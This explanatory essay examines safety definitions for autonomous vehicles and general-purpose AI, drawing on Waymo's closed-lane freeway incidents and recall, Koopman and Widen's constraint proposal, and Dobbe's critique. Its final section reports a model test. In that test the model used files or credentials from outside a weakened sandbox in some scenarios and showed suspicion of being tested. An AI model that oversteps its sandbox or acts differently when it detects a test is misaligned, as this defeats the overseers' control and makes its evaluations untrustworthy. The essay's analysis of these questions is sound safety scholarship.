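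Waymo later resumed freeway rides. Its cars were involved in eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car tried to get around police who were holding back traffic and briefly drove on the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesman calls the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. He says similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November, Waymo still had no permanent fix.

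ISO 21448's search for unknown hazards could not have prevented the autumn incidents, because Waymo had known about the hazard for months. The failure was in the repair, or in the checks on whether it had worked. Waymo temporarily narrowed the ODD, replacing a limit that its cars could not reliably detect (a closed lane) with one that they can look up on a map.

### Koopman and Widen's four gaps

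Koopman and Widen argue that the problems with driverless cars lie in how safety is defined as well as in individual defects. They identify four jobs that human drivers used to do, which current definitions largely take for granted, and propose a change for each.

| What a human driver handled | Example | Proposed change to the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises in an open world | A bus that bends in the middle | Safety engineering continues for the system's whole life |
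| Staying within operating limits | Sudden heavy rain | A safety case no longer covers only "a given environment" |
| Fitting in with other people and services | A large fire a few blocks ahead | Harmful side effects on society count as losses, and people other than the designers help set the limits |
| Obeying the law and social norms | A stop sign at an empty junction | The system must meet constraints as well as reduce risk |

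A human driver who saw the fire in the third row might take another street to stay out of the way. A robotaxi that drove on could hold up the fire crews without breaking any traffic rule. In the same part of their 2024 paper, Koopman and Widen mention a lane that looks open but is meant for construction vehicles. A driver could tell this from the "road closed" signs in the lanes beside it. In 2026, Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes.

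Under Koopman and Widen's proposal, a system is acceptable if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders place on risk or on anything else about the system. The absence of unreasonable risk would normally be one constraint and a positive risk balance could be another, so the constraints can include the older definitions. Another constraint might require a car to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the software estimates no risk of a collision. Koopman and Widen would also replace "safe" with "acceptably safe", much as Guide 51 advises.

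They considered keeping the definitions and asking people to interpret them more broadly, but rejected this because companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to choose whichever interpretation is cheapest to meet.

### What the constraints catch

The incursions into closed lanes show the proposal's main advantage. Nobody was hurt, so there was no accident in Leveson's sense, and Waymo's overall record on injury crashes easily met the test of a positive risk balance. But the cars would have violated a constraint to stay out of closed lanes eleven times in six weeks. The DMV seems to have reasoned similarly, since Waymo's good record elsewhere did not make up for the incursions. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles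 before it reopens the freeways.

This case is a better argument against relying on total risk than against the existing standards. A car moving at speed among road workers is a hazard by any definition, and an engineer following ISO 21448 should have treated it as one. Braun and colleagues also worry about relying on total risk, but they think engineers still need it because nobody can foresee every event in an open environment and deal with each one separately.

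Constraints are more useful when the harm lies in a pattern of incidents. Of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. None of the 11 would look important alone. Koopman and Widen would let stakeholders limit how concentrated incidents can be in one area. They acknowledge that the Tenderloin is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews, so a fair limit would have to allow for that. If 15 per cent of all encounters between robotaxis and emergency crews took place there, 11 incidents out of 74 would be about as many as expected.

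Their definition of a loss may be too broad, however. They worry that robotaxis will draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars, and so increase deaths across the transport system. That could well happen, but it depends on fares, timetables and city budgets, and an engineer can't fix it by changing how the car drives. If those deaths count as losses, a safety case would have to resolve questions of transport policy.

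Writing a constraint down also doesn't make a car obey it. The law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to keep its cars from passing such buses. But most of the known violations came after the company said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal regulators opened an inquiry in November 2026.

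### Can anyone certify an open-ended list?

To certify that a system meets all its constraints, a certifier has to know what they are. Koopman and Widen accept that some will be unknown at release, such as those set by future court decisions. A certifier could therefore only check the system against the constraints listed on a certain date, with a procedure for adding to the list. A later court ruling could then make a car unacceptable without any change to its software. The British test of reasonable practicability also becomes stricter over time.

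Constraints can also conflict. If a fire engine approaches and the only free space is a closed lane, a car can't both leave the traffic lanes and stay out of the closed one. Waymo's June recall notice suggests that such conflicts happen in practice. It lists as one cause that the software prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of the construction zone. A list of constraints therefore needs an order of priority, and the people who wrote the items may not agree on one.

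Driving tests can't show that a car never enters a closed lane, so a regulator would have to ask for evidence that it does so at most once in, say, 10,000 closures. By the 3/T rule, a fleet would have to pass 30,000 closures in a row without entering one. That is feasible, since it would take two months at 500 closures a day, but it turns the constraint back into a risk threshold.

The proposal still differs from a single test of total risk, because success on one item can't compensate for failure on another. A certifier can check each item on a dated list like this, but nobody can certify that a system meets "all safety constraints" if those include constraints nobody has thought of.

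### Waymo's alternative

Waymo bases its safety argument on the absence of unreasonable risk. Its researchers, led by Francesca Favarò, described the method in 2023 in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. They sort hazards by whether they come from the system's architecture (such as a failed computer), how the car drives, or how the service is run. Before releasing software, the company checks it against acceptance criteria, some for total risk and others for how the car behaves in particular events. After the release, it compares its predictions with what happens on the road.

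Waymo's method already uses several criteria, so it is broader than the positive risk balance that, according to Koopman and Widen, the company emphasises in public. The clearest difference from their proposal is that Waymo chooses its own criteria and decides whether it has met them, while Koopman and Widen want outside bodies, such as a fire department, to set some of the limits.

Waymo's approach is practical because the company can finish checking a list it controls and reach a decision. It also knows its software better than any outsider does. The freeway incidents show the weakness of letting Waymo judge its own cars. It decided that its repaired cars were ready to return to the freeways, and they kept entering closed lanes for weeks. It stopped the rides nationwide only after California had ordered it off the state's freeways. This is a good reason to let someone outside the company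 set a limit, though one bad decision doesn't show that the method usually fails.

### Systems with no fixed use

A robotaxi has a single job, even if the streets are unpredictable, whereas a general-purpose AI model may write a birthday poem for one user and the code for a hospital pump for the next. Medical device standards set the scope of safety by a product's intended use and any misuse its maker could reasonably foresee, but a general-purpose model is intended for nearly anything people do with words.

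The best-known definitions of AI safety differ in how they deal with learning and open environments. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) borrows a definition from an international standard, under which a safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, as Dobbe quotes it, defines safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Lin and colleagues define it as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about how and where people will use the system.

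| Definition | What the system must avoid | In what conditions | Does it cover deliberate misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2023 | States that endanger people, property or the environment | Defined ones | Not explicitly; security is a separate quality |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Harmful outputs, such as dangerous information or costly malfunctions | Not stated | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Unintended harm to people, environments or institutions | Uncertain ones | No |

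Suppose a user tricks a model into explaining how to disable a train's door interlock. This is a safety failure by the 2025 report's definition. Lin and colleagues would call it a security failure because the user meant to cause harm. Under NIST's wording, the answer depends on whether the defined conditions include dishonest users, and it would be strange to leave them out for a model open to the public.

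NIST's definition is closest to ordinary engineering and suits a hospital that uses a model for one task. It is harder to apply to the model itself, since nobody has defined its conditions. The 2025 report avoids that problem by focusing on outputs, but whether an output is harmful often depends on who receives it. The correct dose of a medicine for an adult may be dangerous for a child. Dobbe also objects that the report's glossary describes an AI system as a model with its interface and filters, and leaves out the user. An analyst who followed it might overlook remedies such as training staff or banning a particular use.

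### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. In system safety, he argues, engineers begin with a use and its hazards, and work out from these what each component must do. The builders of a general-purpose model can't do this, because other companies will decide later what to use it for. He also applies Leveson's "curse of flexibility" to AI. Software has few of the physical limits that constrain a bridge designer, so people keep adding functions until nobody understands the result. Nobody fully understands how a large AI model works either, and filters added afterwards can reduce the risk of a bad output but not eliminate it.

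Taken literally, the claim is too strong. A hospital could use a general-purpose model only to draft appointment letters, which staff then check. That system has a defined use and environment, so the hospital could write an ordinary safety case for it, even though the model itself is still general-purpose. Dobbe's own position is also milder than the claim. Asked whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe, he answers "In some ways, yes", and he advises using simpler models in many safety-critical settings.

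His objection is much stronger against a developer that releases a model to the public, because a safety case needs a given use and a given environment, and a public release has neither. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives other reasons why the traditional method is hard to apply. Developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it, instead of specifying it beforehand. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so developers argue that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces, but nobody certified that baseline. A supplier may also update the model without notice, leaving the hospital with evidence about a version it no longer uses.

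Developers can partly get around the lack of a defined environment by making an inability argument, in which they try to show that a model can't do a particular kind of harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack, even when skilled testers try to make it. If a model lacks an ability, it doesn't matter who is using it or why. But the argument depends on the testers having tried hard enough, and someone may later give the model better tools or further training. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't use the ability to do harm, and both depend on circumstances.

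Lee and colleagues respond with reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and recommend updating a safety case whenever the model or the test results change. This would keep the hospital's evidence current, but it doesn't show how much evidence is enough.

### A rating of "low"

Developers tend to grade particular risks instead of declaring a model safe. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives some of the evidence. When testers put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), it used files or credentials from outside in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

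This is a large improvement, but a comparison with an older model can't show that the remaining risk is low. The 3.1 per cent is the chance of a bad action once a barrier is weak, so the overall risk also depends on how often barriers are weak in real use, which has to be estimated separately. If a barrier were weak in one task in 10,000, the model would overstep in about one task in 320,000, or about 31 times a day in a service that handled ten million tasks a day. How serious that is depends on what the model can reach when it oversteps.

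The tests may also be poor predictors of behavior in ordinary use. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often produced text expressing suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in the real world harder to predict. Engineers have always had to ask whether a test resembles the conditions of use. With a model, unlike a train door, they must also ask whether it behaves differently because it has detected the test.

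Even so, a graded rating is not the contradiction that Dobbe describes, because it concerns one version of one model and one kind of harm, and a critic can dispute the evidence for it. The US military similarly accepts stated risks, but it needs its users' agreement for the gravest ones, whereas Anthropic assigned this rating to its own product. The rating also doesn't cover other harms, so a hospital that wanted to use Mythos 5.2 to calculate doses would still have to find out how often it got them wrong and who would catch the errors.
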